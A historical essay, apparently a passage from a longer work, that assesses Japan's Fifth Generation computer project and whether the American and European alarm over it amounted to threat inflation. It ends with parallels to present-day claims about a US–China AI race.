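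MCC did try to give computers common sense, a problem McCarthy had found nobody working on at ICOT. In 1984 it recruited Doug Lenat from Stanford to do this by writing down millions of everyday facts, a project he called Cyc. After MCC had funded Cyc for ten years, Texas Monthly reported that nobody could say whether it would change the world or prove a waste of time. At that point Lenat expected Cyc to read children's books in about a year. MCC's more reliable successes were in chip packaging.

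Alvey and ESPRIT are harder to judge because neither tied its success to building a thinking machine, but they did not make Britain or the European Community the leader in AI.

### Did the warning prevent the outcome it predicted?

A defender of Feigenbaum and McCorduck could argue that their warning was correct and that the American response to it prevented a Japanese lead. On this view, without the alarm the United States would have carried on as before, and Japan would have used the Fifth Generation project to take the lead in AI and then in computing. The defender would credit the alarm with producing Strategic Computing and MCC, and credit these with keeping America ahead.

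For this to be true, Japan must have been on course to lead, and the Western programmes must have stopped it.

Some evidence supports this view. Roland and Shiman wrote that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the ten years of Strategic Computing, and they thought the programme had played an important role. They also credited many others, including MCC, the chip manufacturers, Microsoft and Hollywood, whose special effects advanced computer graphics. The money was large enough to matter, since a billion dollars was more than Kahn's office had spent on all its research in its first two decades. American AI also depended heavily on the Pentagon, so without the new money it might have had much less funding that decade.

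But ICOT's worst problems, above all its unusual programming language and special machines, arose in Japan without any involvement from DARPA or MCC. Speech and common sense were hard scientific problems that ICOT would have faced even if Congress had never funded a response.

American competition made ICOT's machines obsolete, since ordinary workstations caught up with the smaller ones. But the improvement in ordinary computers came mainly from the commercial market, and it hurt the American programmes too. In about 1985, Feigenbaum's laboratory began to study how AI programs could run on several processors at once, with money from Strategic Computing. He recalled that ordinary computers were getting ten times faster roughly every three years. Few customers needed a machine with a handful of processors if they could wait for a faster single one, and this put several American companies that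 made such machines out of business.

The Western programmes' record also counts against the defence. They did not build the reasoning machines that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described, so they cannot have kept Japan from leading by building them first. The best exception is speech recognition, where Strategic Computing made real progress and may deserve some credit for the American position.

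Most of America's strength in computing came from microprocessors, software and personal computers, which owed little to the four programmes. IBM had brought out its PC in August 1981, two months before MITI's conference. Kahn did not appreciate how important personal computers would become, and most computer professionals were contemptuous of them. Roland and Shiman observed that what companies spent on research to compete in this market eventually far exceeded the billion dollars spent on Strategic Computing.

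One adviser, Frederick Brooks, did foresee this. Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important mainframes, served on the Defense Science Board panel that reviewed military uses of the new technology. In the panel's December 1984 report, he doubted that AI was ready and recommended powerful microcomputers instead, which he thought market forces were already driving in a healthy direction. He feared that the Pentagon would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve.

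Japan's weakness in software also had little to do with the Western response. In 1993 Feigenbaum took his students to Japan to interview software companies, and he called the resulting paper "Japanese Software: Where's the Walkman?" because he had found no Japanese software to compare with Sony's portable cassette player. Strategic Computing may have helped American programmers, but it did not hinder Japanese companies' work on software.

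It is hard to say how much less the United States would have done without the alarm. To estimate that, one would need to know what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after the new money arrived, and Alic complained that Roland and Shiman did not try to show this. American research would not have stopped, since Kahn's office already had $82 million in 1982.

The claim that the Western response kept Japan from leading cannot be disproved, but it is weak. The United States was ahead in almost every important part of computing in 1981, and the alarm probably helped it extend its lead in AI. There is little reason to think that Japan would have overtaken it without that response. Where Japanese companies were strong, as in fuzzy logic and the practical use of expert systems, the Western programmes did not hold them back.

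### What the programmes left behind

Even if the programmes did not save the United States from Japan, they did a lot of good. Kahn had wanted to give university researchers the money and equipment they had lacked since the 1970s, and to train their successors. Roland and Shiman considered this support and training one of the most successful parts of Strategic Computing. MOSIS, a service Kahn had started before the programme, let students and researchers submit their own chip designs electronically and get back working chips to test.

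DARPA also supported several computers with large numbers of processors, including Intel's Touchstone and Thinking Machines' Connection Machine. These computers showed that such designs could do useful work, but they were very hard to program for most purposes and had few ordinary customers. About 90 percent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and the company went bankrupt.

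After DARPA cancelled its unmanned vehicle, Carnegie Mellon University kept developing its own self-driving vehicles. By 2002 they could do far more than any in 1983, but less than DARPA had promised.

Feigenbaum's parallel computing research had to wait longer. His group had tested its ideas only in software simulations, and specialists who built real machines did not trust the results. But by 2007 chip makers were running out of ways to speed up a single processor, and ordinary personal computers had begun to contain several processors. Feigenbaum thought it was time for someone to go back to the old papers and try again.

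## Why did Western observers overestimate the project, and was it threat inflation?

Politicians, journalists and computer scientists overestimated the Fifth Generation project for different reasons. Most people in Washington and the press reasoned that because MITI seemed to have won the race in memory chips, it would probably win the next technology race too. Feigenbaum knew far more about AI, but the Japanese had adopted his theory of intelligence, which probably made their plan look better to him than it was. Many who raised the alarm also stood to gain from the response, although most seem to have believed what they said.

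Some of the alarm was threat inflation, as political scientists use the term, but some was a reasonable reaction to what people knew in 1983.

### Success at catching up

When the alarm began, Americans already had an explanation for Japan's growth that centred on MITI. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson set it out in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* in the summer of 1982. In his account, the ministry chose the industries that mattered most and steered investment towards them. It used tax breaks, access to government finance and tariffs to keep business on its side. According to Tonks's *Looking East*, a history of what American Democrats took from the Japanese example, this became the accepted view in American politics.

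Several of Johnson's readers wanted a similar industrial policy in the United States. The economist Lester Thurow had already argued in 1980 that the state should invest in "sunrise" industries such as computing, and wrote that "Japan Inc. needs to be met with U.S.A. Inc." Robert Reich praised Japan's ability to move into high technology in *The Atlantic Monthly* in March 1983, just before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book appeared. People who wanted an American industrial policy had a reason to think highly of the Japanese one, whether or not they knew anything about logic programming.

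Japan's success in other industries explains much of the political alarm. Anthony Battista, a congressional staff member who wanted more money for Strategic Computing, pointed to cars and chips. But Japanese companies had succeeded in those industries by improving existing products, and nobody yet had a machine that understood ordinary speech.

MITI's record explains less about the specialists. McCarthy respected Japanese engineering and still doubted the project's AI goals.

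### Goals taken as forecasts

The committee that planned the project called its targets provisional and deliberately set them high to encourage original work. Targets chosen that way are poor evidence of what the planners expect. If a planner thinks researchers do their best work with a one-in-three chance of success and sets targets accordingly, the researchers should miss two out of three even if the planner has judged the odds correctly.

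The plan may also have been broad partly to win support. Feigenbaum recalled in a Computer History Museum oral history that the Japanese included parallel computing to get a consensus at home for such a large expenditure.

Western readers mostly dropped the qualifications. Computer scientists had less excuse than journalists, because they wrote this kind of document themselves. DARPA's plan for Strategic Computing, for example, included an unmanned vehicle that the agency later had to cancel.

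Still, the ambitious targets alone do not explain why some observers believed them. McCarthy and Weizenbaum knew about the same goals as Feigenbaum and McCorduck but drew very different conclusions. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called the optimism behind the goals "justified", a judgment that required some reason beyond the goals themselves.

### Feigenbaum's own theory

McCorduck recalled in her memoir that the Japanese had based their plan on Feigenbaum's "knowledge principle", which holds that intelligent behaviour comes from deep and specific knowledge, and not just from the power to reason. When she visited Japan in 1982 with Feigenbaum and his wife Penny Nii, a Japanese-born knowledge engineer, the couple had disciples in every company they called on. McCorduck described them as "demigods" there. They sat through the demonstrations, asked careful questions and encouraged everybody. Feigenbaum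 told her that he sometimes felt like the slab in the film *2001*, coming back now and then to check on everyone's progress, finding that they weren't there yet and telling them to keep at it.

The Japanese government was preparing to spend a great deal of money on an idea that Feigenbaum had spent years promoting. He seemed an ideal witness because he had seen the plan early and knew the people involved, but few people could impartially judge a plan that so strongly endorsed their own work.

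Yet Feigenbaum's principle, applied strictly, was a reason to doubt the project, because ICOT's most precise goals were about speed and parallel hardware rather than knowledge. McCorduck, summarising the evaluation that Feigenbaum and Shrobe published in 1993, wrote that the lack of parallel machines had been a much smaller problem for AI than the lack of ways to handle very large stores of knowledge. Feigenbaum could have made that criticism ten years earlier on the basis of his own principle.

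His faith in knowledge engineering explains why he thought the Japanese had chosen the right direction, but not why he was so confident they would succeed. Not everyone in computing shared that faith. At a party in April 1983, Alan Hoffman of IBM's research staff told McCorduck that he saw no progress in expert systems and that their accomplishments were "puny".

### Two projects and an unfamiliar language

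People who confused the Fifth Generation project with the Superspeed project had an extra reason to worry, because Hitachi and Fujitsu had announced impressive supercomputers while ICOT still had almost nothing to show.

This mistake mainly affected people who heard the story second-hand, such as newspaper readers, members of Congress and some intelligence officials. It can't explain the book's claims, since McCorduck wrote in the ACM's journal that Japan's supercomputer project was separate.

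The language barrier is a less convincing explanation. The planning report, the conference minutes and Fuchi's account of the project were all available in English. Feigenbaum travelled to Japan often but never learned Japanese, which he called a "tragedy" when the computer scientist Donald Knuth interviewed him for the Computer History Museum's *Edward Feigenbaum* (2007). However, Nii went with him on the company visits. Unger did read Japanese, but he still held a theory about kanji that the planning report hardly supports.

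Western observers knew about the quarrel over money and the companies' reluctance but gave them too little weight. A MITI official had described the quarrel to foreigners at the 1981 conference, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported the reluctance themselves. Someone who read the Japanese press might have learned more about either problem.

### Sputnik and other war stories

Americans already had a model for responding to a rival's technical achievement. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States spent heavily on science and created the agency that became DARPA. Americans also remembered the war with Japan. Tonks notes that President Nixon's commerce secretary said in 1971 that "the Japanese are still fighting the war" by economic means. In the condensed version of their book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck referred to Sun Tzu's treatise on war and mentioned that officers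 of the Japanese Imperial Navy had memorised it.

Sputnik was a misleading comparison for ICOT. The satellite was already in orbit when Americans heard about it, and amateurs could pick up its signal by radio. The rocket that launched it was also direct evidence that the Soviet Union could build long-range missiles. MITI had only announced a plan. ICOT would not open for another six months, and its researchers did not yet know how to do the hardest parts. Japan was also an ally that had invited foreigners to come and listen, while the Soviet Union was an enemy that worked in secret.

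The comparison with Sputnik probably influenced the Western response to the project more than it influenced estimates of Japanese AI. It suggested starting a large national programme at once, which suited people who already wanted one. There is little sign that it changed the minds of specialists who doubted Japanese AI.

### Who stood to gain

By the time the book appeared, Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies whose business was expert systems. Teknowledge had 20 founders, many from his research group at Stanford. IntelliCorp, originally called IntelliGenetics, sold software for building expert systems.

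DARPA paid for much of his research and helped fund *The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia of the field that he edited. He recalled that DARPA did not make researchers justify each dollar by its contribution to defence, and asked only "What are you contributing to science?" He was open about wanting the book to reach the people in government who would have to fund AI.

If Feigenbaum's warning succeeded, it would therefore help his laboratory, his companies and his field. That is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that he was insincere. He had been spreading the knowledge principle well before MITI's conference. McCorduck recalled him saying that he followed the example of Herbert Simon, who used every opportunity to explain his ideas to a new audience. In 1993, Feigenbaum also put his name to an evaluation that contradicted his own forecast, which he would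 have had little reason to do if he had merely used Japan to raise money.

Others who gave warnings also combined expertise with self-interest. The scientists at Los Alamos wanted better supercomputers, Control Data sold them, and the chip makers were asking the US government for help.

IBM had much to lose to Japan but did not want to promote AI. Ralph Gomory, its head of research, told McCorduck that the company was in a life-and-death struggle, but he was talking about everything from components to software. A legislative assistant also told her that IBM would accept large government spending on new computers as long as nobody called them AI machines. This account is second-hand, but it fits IBM's long-standing worry that talk of intelligent computers would frighten its customers.

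Interests may have had their greatest effect on whose opinions reached Congress. A Cato Institute chapter on American foreign policy describes how, when a policy's costs are spread thinly and its benefits go to a few, the beneficiaries organise and inflate threats to promote themselves, while hardly anyone organises against them.

Strategic Computing fits this explanation well. DARPA estimated its cost at $600 million over five years, or about 50 cents a year for each American. That was too little for any taxpayer to learn the technology and go to Washington to oppose the program, but researchers and computer companies had good reasons to go.

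### How large was the project?

An outsider could check the project's size with simple arithmetic, though the published budgets look very inconsistent. Ishikawa reported that the project received 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. The figure in 1984 accounts was $500 million, and in 2007 Feigenbaum remembered about $1 billion.

Exchange rates explain some of the confusion. Ishikawa's conversion implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar, but in the early 1980s a dollar bought roughly 240 yen. At the earlier rate, 54 billion yen was only about $225 million.

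This also means Feigenbaum and McCorduck's figure was less accurate than it looks. Their $450 million was worth about 100 billion yen at the 1981 exchange rate. It seems close to the $417 million in Ishikawa's report only because the yen later rose so much. In yen, the project received little more than half of what they had led readers to expect.

Feigenbaum's $1 billion probably includes company money that was hoped for but not budgeted. The book had said that companies would match or double the government's $450 million, and matching alone would bring the total to $900 million.

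IBM spent about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1983. The table compares each version of the project's budget with that sum.

| Figure for the project | Total | Average per year | As a share of IBM's 1983 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount received (Ishikawa) | $417 million | $38 million over 11 fiscal years | 1.5% |
| Plan reported in the 1983 book | $450 million | $45 million over 10 years | 1.8% |
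| Accounts in 1984 | $500 million | $50 million over 10 years | 2% |
| Feigenbaum's recollection | $1 billion | $100 million over 10 years | 4% |

IBM alone outspent even the largest version of the project by 25 to 1. The real gap was wider at first, because the initial stage cost only about $12 million a year.

IBM, however, spent its money on everything from disk drives to mainframes, and a small project could still beat a much larger company in a field that company neglected. A better comparison for AI is DARPA's computing office, which had $82 million in 1982. That was about seven times the Fifth Generation project's average annual funding in its initial stage, though the office also paid for research outside AI.

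The project's staff was also small. Ishikawa counted around 100 young engineers over the life of the project, and ICOT had 42 researchers in April 1984. Dividing $38 million a year by 100 engineers gives $380,000 each a year, far more than their salaries could have cost. Much of the money went to the companies that built the prototypes.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck could have done most of this arithmetic in 1983, since they had the $450 million figure and had seen ICOT's offices. The result should have made people hesitate before likening ICOT to the space programme, though it would not have proved that the project would fail, because small teams sometimes make great discoveries.

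### What counts as threat inflation

Much of the scholarship on threat inflation comes from the debate over the Iraq War. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as "the attempt by elites to create concern for a threat" beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify. They add that many scholars consider the definition imperfect.

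The definition of threat inflation is awkward to apply here because hardly any expert on Japanese computing was disinterested; even the sceptics had research programmes to protect. The word "attempt" also leaves unclear whether people must know they are exaggerating.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argued that the Bush administration had greatly exaggerated its case for the war, and that parts of it had no basis at all. His definition is easier to use because it lists signs that one can look for in the argument itself, without reading anyone's mind:

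1. The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
2. They assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
3. They apply a double standard to the evidence, in favour of the worst case.
4. They rest on circular reasoning.

The tests are fair only if they exclude the project's outcome. By late 1983 a careful observer could have known how provisional the targets were and how small ICOT was, but also how quickly Japan had taken over the market for the newest memory chip.

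The warnings about memory chips and scientific supercomputers were well within the range of informed opinion at the time. The forecast that ICOT would largely succeed was too, though it was near the optimistic end. The claim that AI would make Japan the world's dominant industrial power went much too far, because the Japanese planners had not predicted it and nothing ICOT had done by 1983 supported it.

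For Feigenbaum and McCorduck's main warning to come true, the research had to work, Japanese companies had to turn it into products, Americans had to fail to keep up, and the products had to matter enough to reorder world industry. Their book leaned towards alarm on all four points, but it also described ICOT's weaknesses, which people determined to frighten their readers would have left out. It therefore only partly fits the pattern of threat inflation through worst-case assumptions.

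Some Western observers applied double standards when comparing Japan with the United States. The clearest example is the Lax panel's lopsided comparison of American and Japanese spending, though that looks careless rather than deliberate. Feigenbaum and McCorduck similarly gave Japan credit for research it had barely begun when they wrote that the American lead was shrinking by a day every day.

Western assessments of the project contained little circular reasoning. Feigenbaum and McCorduck came closest when they urged Americans to act because Britain and France were already drawing up plans. Those plans were responses to MITI's announcement, so they added no evidence about what Japan could do.

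On these tests, the book's boldest claims were inflated, while its more modest ones were ordinary forecasts that proved wrong. The book would count as threat inflation on a literal reading of Thrall and Cramer's definition, because it was written to create concern and went further than the evidence allowed. But many people take the term to imply deceit, and there is no good evidence of that here. Garvey's view that the project was no threat at all goes too far in the other direction.

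The case against Robert Cooper of DARPA is much stronger, because he later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat to get money from Congress without believing in it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives other examples of officials who deliberately talked up a threat. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state who helped convince Americans of the dangers of communism in the late 1940s, acknowledged that doing so had sometimes required rhetoric that was "clearer than truth". During the Iraq War, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told his staff to "keep elevating the threat". Cooper used similar tactics, though he wanted a research programme rather than public support for a war.

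### The missile gap

The best-known American example of threat inflation from the Cold War is the missile gap. In the late 1950s, after Sputnik, American intelligence estimates projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet Union, the intelligence agencies put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, which meant the United States was well ahead.

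A Cato Institute essay argues that Americans exaggerated the direct military threat from communism throughout the Cold War. The rival helped create both the missile gap scare and the Fifth Generation alarm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and the Japanese committee wrote that its machines would approach human intelligence, so Americans who repeated these claims could truthfully attribute them to the other side.

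But the missile gap was a mistake about whether a secretive enemy had certain weapons, which a good photograph could settle. The people who overestimated ICOT had far better access to their subject than the intelligence agencies did in 1958, but they faced the much harder task of predicting whether its researchers would learn to make a computer understand speech.

### Why a small risk can be worth insuring against

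Someone who thought Japan would probably not take the lead could still have supported a large American programme. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the project had a 40 percent chance of meeting most of its goals. If it did, Japanese companies would have a 50 percent chance of turning the results into products that dominated the market. If they managed that, there would be a 50 percent chance that American companies couldn't catch up. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

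Now suppose that losing the lead would cost the United States $50 billion, and that a research programme costing $1 billion would cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent:

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the lead | 10% | 5% |
| Average loss | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Cost of the programme | none | $1 billion |
| Total | $5 billion | $3.5 billion |

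The programme is worth funding because it saves $1.5 billion on average after its own cost, even though Japan would fail to take the lead nine times out of ten without it. Someone who confidently predicted a Japanese win would therefore be giving Congress sound budget advice based on a bad forecast.

The probabilities still matter. If the programme could only cut the risk from 10 to 9 percent, it would reduce the average loss by $500 million but cost $1 billion. If its advocates claimed that the risk was 60 percent and that the programme would halve it, it would seem to reduce the average loss by $15 billion. Congress might then pay many times what the programme was worth.

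Feigenbaum and McCorduck could have argued that the project posed a modest chance of a serious loss and that the West should insure against it. They called the project a gamble and pointed out that even partial success would matter. But they mostly wrote a forecast, which was harder to defend. Sixteen publishers were invited to bid for their book, and a book making the more cautious argument would probably not have been offered to so many.

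People who make security policy often think like buyers of insurance. A 2016 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, observed that security policy leans heavily towards detecting threats as early as possible. After a war, people ask whether earlier action would have prevented it. The article warned that this way of thinking can lead to avoidable violence. The false alarm about ICOT did much less harm. It mainly used up money and researchers' time, and some of the research was useful anyway.

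### What the authors said later

Neither Feigenbaum nor McCorduck later claimed that the book's main prediction had come true. In 2007, Feigenbaum defended the book mostly by its effects, saying it had sold widely, caught people's attention and helped to launch Strategic Computing. He also said he had wanted to write about Japan's intention to "essentially close the gap with Americans in computation". That is a much more modest claim than the book's prediction that Japan would become the world's dominant industrial power, and it would have held up much better.

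In the same interview he recalled reading somewhere that "it's okay to be wrong as long as you're not boring". He was praising McCorduck for making the book readable, not confessing to errors, but the remark suggests that a lively story mattered a good deal to him, and the book's liveliest passages are among its least accurate.

McCorduck conceded in her memoir that the project "didn't quite turn out as the Japanese hoped". Drawing on Feigenbaum and Shrobe's evaluation, she still credited it with showing that Japan could innovate in computer design and with attracting talented young people to AI. These are fair points about ICOT, but they don't make the book's forecast any more accurate.

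She also mentioned an argument that the project was ahead of its time because its several levels of programming anticipated deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The resemblance is slight, since ICOT's programmers wrote the rules themselves.

Her remark that Japanese roboticists are now world leaders is also a weak defence, since robots were never ICOT's main work. She added that Japan had no suitable robots ready when the Fukushima nuclear plant melted down in 2011. She blamed officials who had believed such a disaster could not happen in Japan and so saw no point in paying for robots that could withstand the radiation.

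After Gomory complained that the book was unfair to IBM, McCorduck visited the company's main laboratory and revised the paperback. She also pointed out, correctly, that she and Feigenbaum had expressed doubts in the book about the project.

### Misjudged rivals in later AI races

Recent writers have raised the same problem about the United States and China. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, treated the response to the Fifth Generation project as a precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wrote that Western observers had often overestimated Chinese progress in AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", but later analysis suggested that existing trends could have predicted its performance. She noted that several scientists who built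 the atomic bomb came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. If the US government ran a project to build AI that matches people at every mental task, she wanted separate staff to assess China, because the builders would have a motive to exaggerate its progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found it far from clear that China was racing to build AI much more capable than people. They thought some Americans who said it was racing believed so, while others might be deliberately inflating the threat, and pointed to lobbying by the technology industry. They warned that China might start racing if Americans kept insisting that it already was. The comparison with the 1980s has limits, since DeepSeek had released a working model that outsiders could test, while ICOT in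 1983 had little more than a plan.
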